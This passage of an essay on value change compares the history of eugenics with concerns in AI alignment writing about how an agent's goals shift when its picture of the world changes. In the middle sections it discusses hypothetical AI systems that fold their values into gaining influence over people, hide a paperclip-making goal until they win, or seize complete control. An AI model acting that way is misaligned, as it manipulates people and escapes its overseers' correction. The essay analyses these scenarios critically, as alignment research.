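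Another reader thought this was a bad comparison, because a child likes cake whether or not there is one in the kitchen, while many believers think that things are good only because God exists. Someone else imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then learns that nobody in its universe has any experiences at all. Ruthenis accepted that the robot would find its universe worthless, but did not think its values would have changed.

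Ruthenis also suggested that we might define values as whatever survives a change of ontology. This makes the claim that values survive such a change impossible to test. Darwin continued to think that the weak are entitled to help, so by this definition that was one of his real values. Galton came to believe that kindness should depend on heredity, so unconditional kindness was never one of his. We can apply the definition only after seeing which values each man kept, so it would not have predicted either outcome.

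To test the claim, someone would have to say in advance which values are real. Ruthenis described a person's deepest values as a structure that a complete model of that person's mind would reveal. Nobody could have examined Galton in this way. Researchers may have a better chance with an AI system, because they can copy it, change what it believes and compare the two versions. If they identified its values before the change and found the same ones afterwards, the claim would have passed a real test. Even that result would matter little to the people Galton thought unfit, because they lost their claim to his kindness whatever his deepest values were.

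In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo asks whether people's values converge or diverge as they understand the world better. An egoist who decides that personal identity is a matter of degree may begin to care about other people who are partly himself, which brings him closer to a utilitarian. But two people who both oppose coercion may diverge if they start to see the mind as a collection of parts, because one may object to forcing herself to do things while the other objects only to forcing others. Kropotkin, Sumner and Galton started with very different values, so their wide disagreement about what evolution implied is not good evidence that the theory drove them apart.

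Ngo's *Value systematization* describes another way values can change, in which an agent replaces several values with one simpler, broader value that seems to cover them all. Ngo sees a conflict between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means keeping one's existing values. Galton gathered the qualities he admired under the single aim of better heredity, while Darwin kept sympathy as a separate value, which made his view less tidy.

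Ngo fears that an AI system might make Galton's choice. If training has taught it to appear trustworthy and to form emotional connections with people, it might combine these into a single value of gaining influence over them. He expects early systems of human-level ability to be more conservative than humans, because tighter limits on size and data force human brains to simplify more. This guess is reasonable, but he offers no experiment to support it.

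### Does selection favour intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, applies natural selection to the goals of machines. Its author accepts that a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its goal, but doubts that realistic training and competition would produce one. Such a machine would have to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed, and resist improvements that might alter its goal. A machine that wanted to become more intelligent and keep its options open would have less to redefine, because these aims make sense under almost any understanding of the world. The author concludes that machines of this second kind will tend to outcompete the paperclip makers.

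The author does not promise that the winners will have human-friendly goals, and says they might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive".

Critics make the good point that a paperclip maker can also pursue intelligence as a means, and put off making paperclips until it has won. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour one machine over another while both behave alike. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* applies similar reasoning to training. Several motives could lead an AI to behave in ways that training rewards, and some people argue that an almost arbitrary long-term goal is among them. The essay answers that a motive must also survive every change in how the machine understands the world. This is true, but it does not show that a paperclip maker would fail.

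A machine that gained complete control early would have no rivals to replace it. The author considers this the central difficulty and replies that keeping control forever would take a great deal of intelligence. But this shows only that the machine would need to be intelligent, and an intelligent machine could still have the goal of making paperclips.

One reader pointed out that ants do extremely well without being clever, and that a world of small, quickly copied programs might favour simple ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the world. That is true, but it makes the argument depend on competition for control, and Huxley's parasites did well in a different kind of competition.

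The essay also suggests that a reflective machine would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A reader answered that people know their own values are an accident of evolution and care about them anyway. T. H. Huxley had said much the same about kindness.

The selection argument could turn out to be false, unlike the claim that real values survive by definition. The author would count it as evidence against the argument if increasingly capable systems kept their original training targets even as their understanding of the world changed greatly. Even if the prediction is right, it does not follow that a universe of growing intelligence would be good. The author thinks richer cognition and understanding might be valuable even without humans, but that is a value judgement and, like Spencer's belief that pleasure is good, it has to come from something other than selection.

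### How far the comparison goes

Eugenics is only one case, and writers on AI are likely to notice it because it went badly. People have also learned that their bodies consist of atoms, and they seem to value one another about as much as before. The history of eugenics shows that a change of ontology can help people attach human worth to a new object, but not how often this happens. Much of the contempt in that history was also older than the theory, so an engineer would be wrong to blame all of it on a new picture of the world.

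A society also differs from a single agent in that its values can change as new people grow up or gain influence, without anyone changing their mind. Most eugenicists of the 1920s were born after the *Origin* appeared, and some of them may never have held the belief that Darwin displaced. An artificial agent in the situation de Blanc describes, by contrast, has to translate a goal that it holds.

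The difference matters even more for correction, since victims, courts and people with older values did much to end compulsory sterilisation. Gillis could reply that a single mind also contains many perspectives. But Carrie Buck's perspective differed from Priddy's because she faced the operation, and the parts of one mind seldom have so much to lose from each other's mistakes.

Those who call the eugenicists' values a case of drift came later, and they judge by the values that prevailed. If eugenics had prevailed instead, its heirs might now regard equal dignity as a superstition that humanity had outgrown. An agent that has just restated its goal will probably approve of the result too, because it judges by the restated goal.

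The verdict on eugenics is more than the opinion of the winners, because some people who held the older values objected at the time, and geneticists refuted many of the eugenicists' predictions using methods the eugenicists accepted. The designers of an AI system could make similar checks. They could ask people who share the original goal whether they accept the system's new version of it, and test any factual claims the system used to justify the change. Neither check would reveal a fault that the designers shared with the system.
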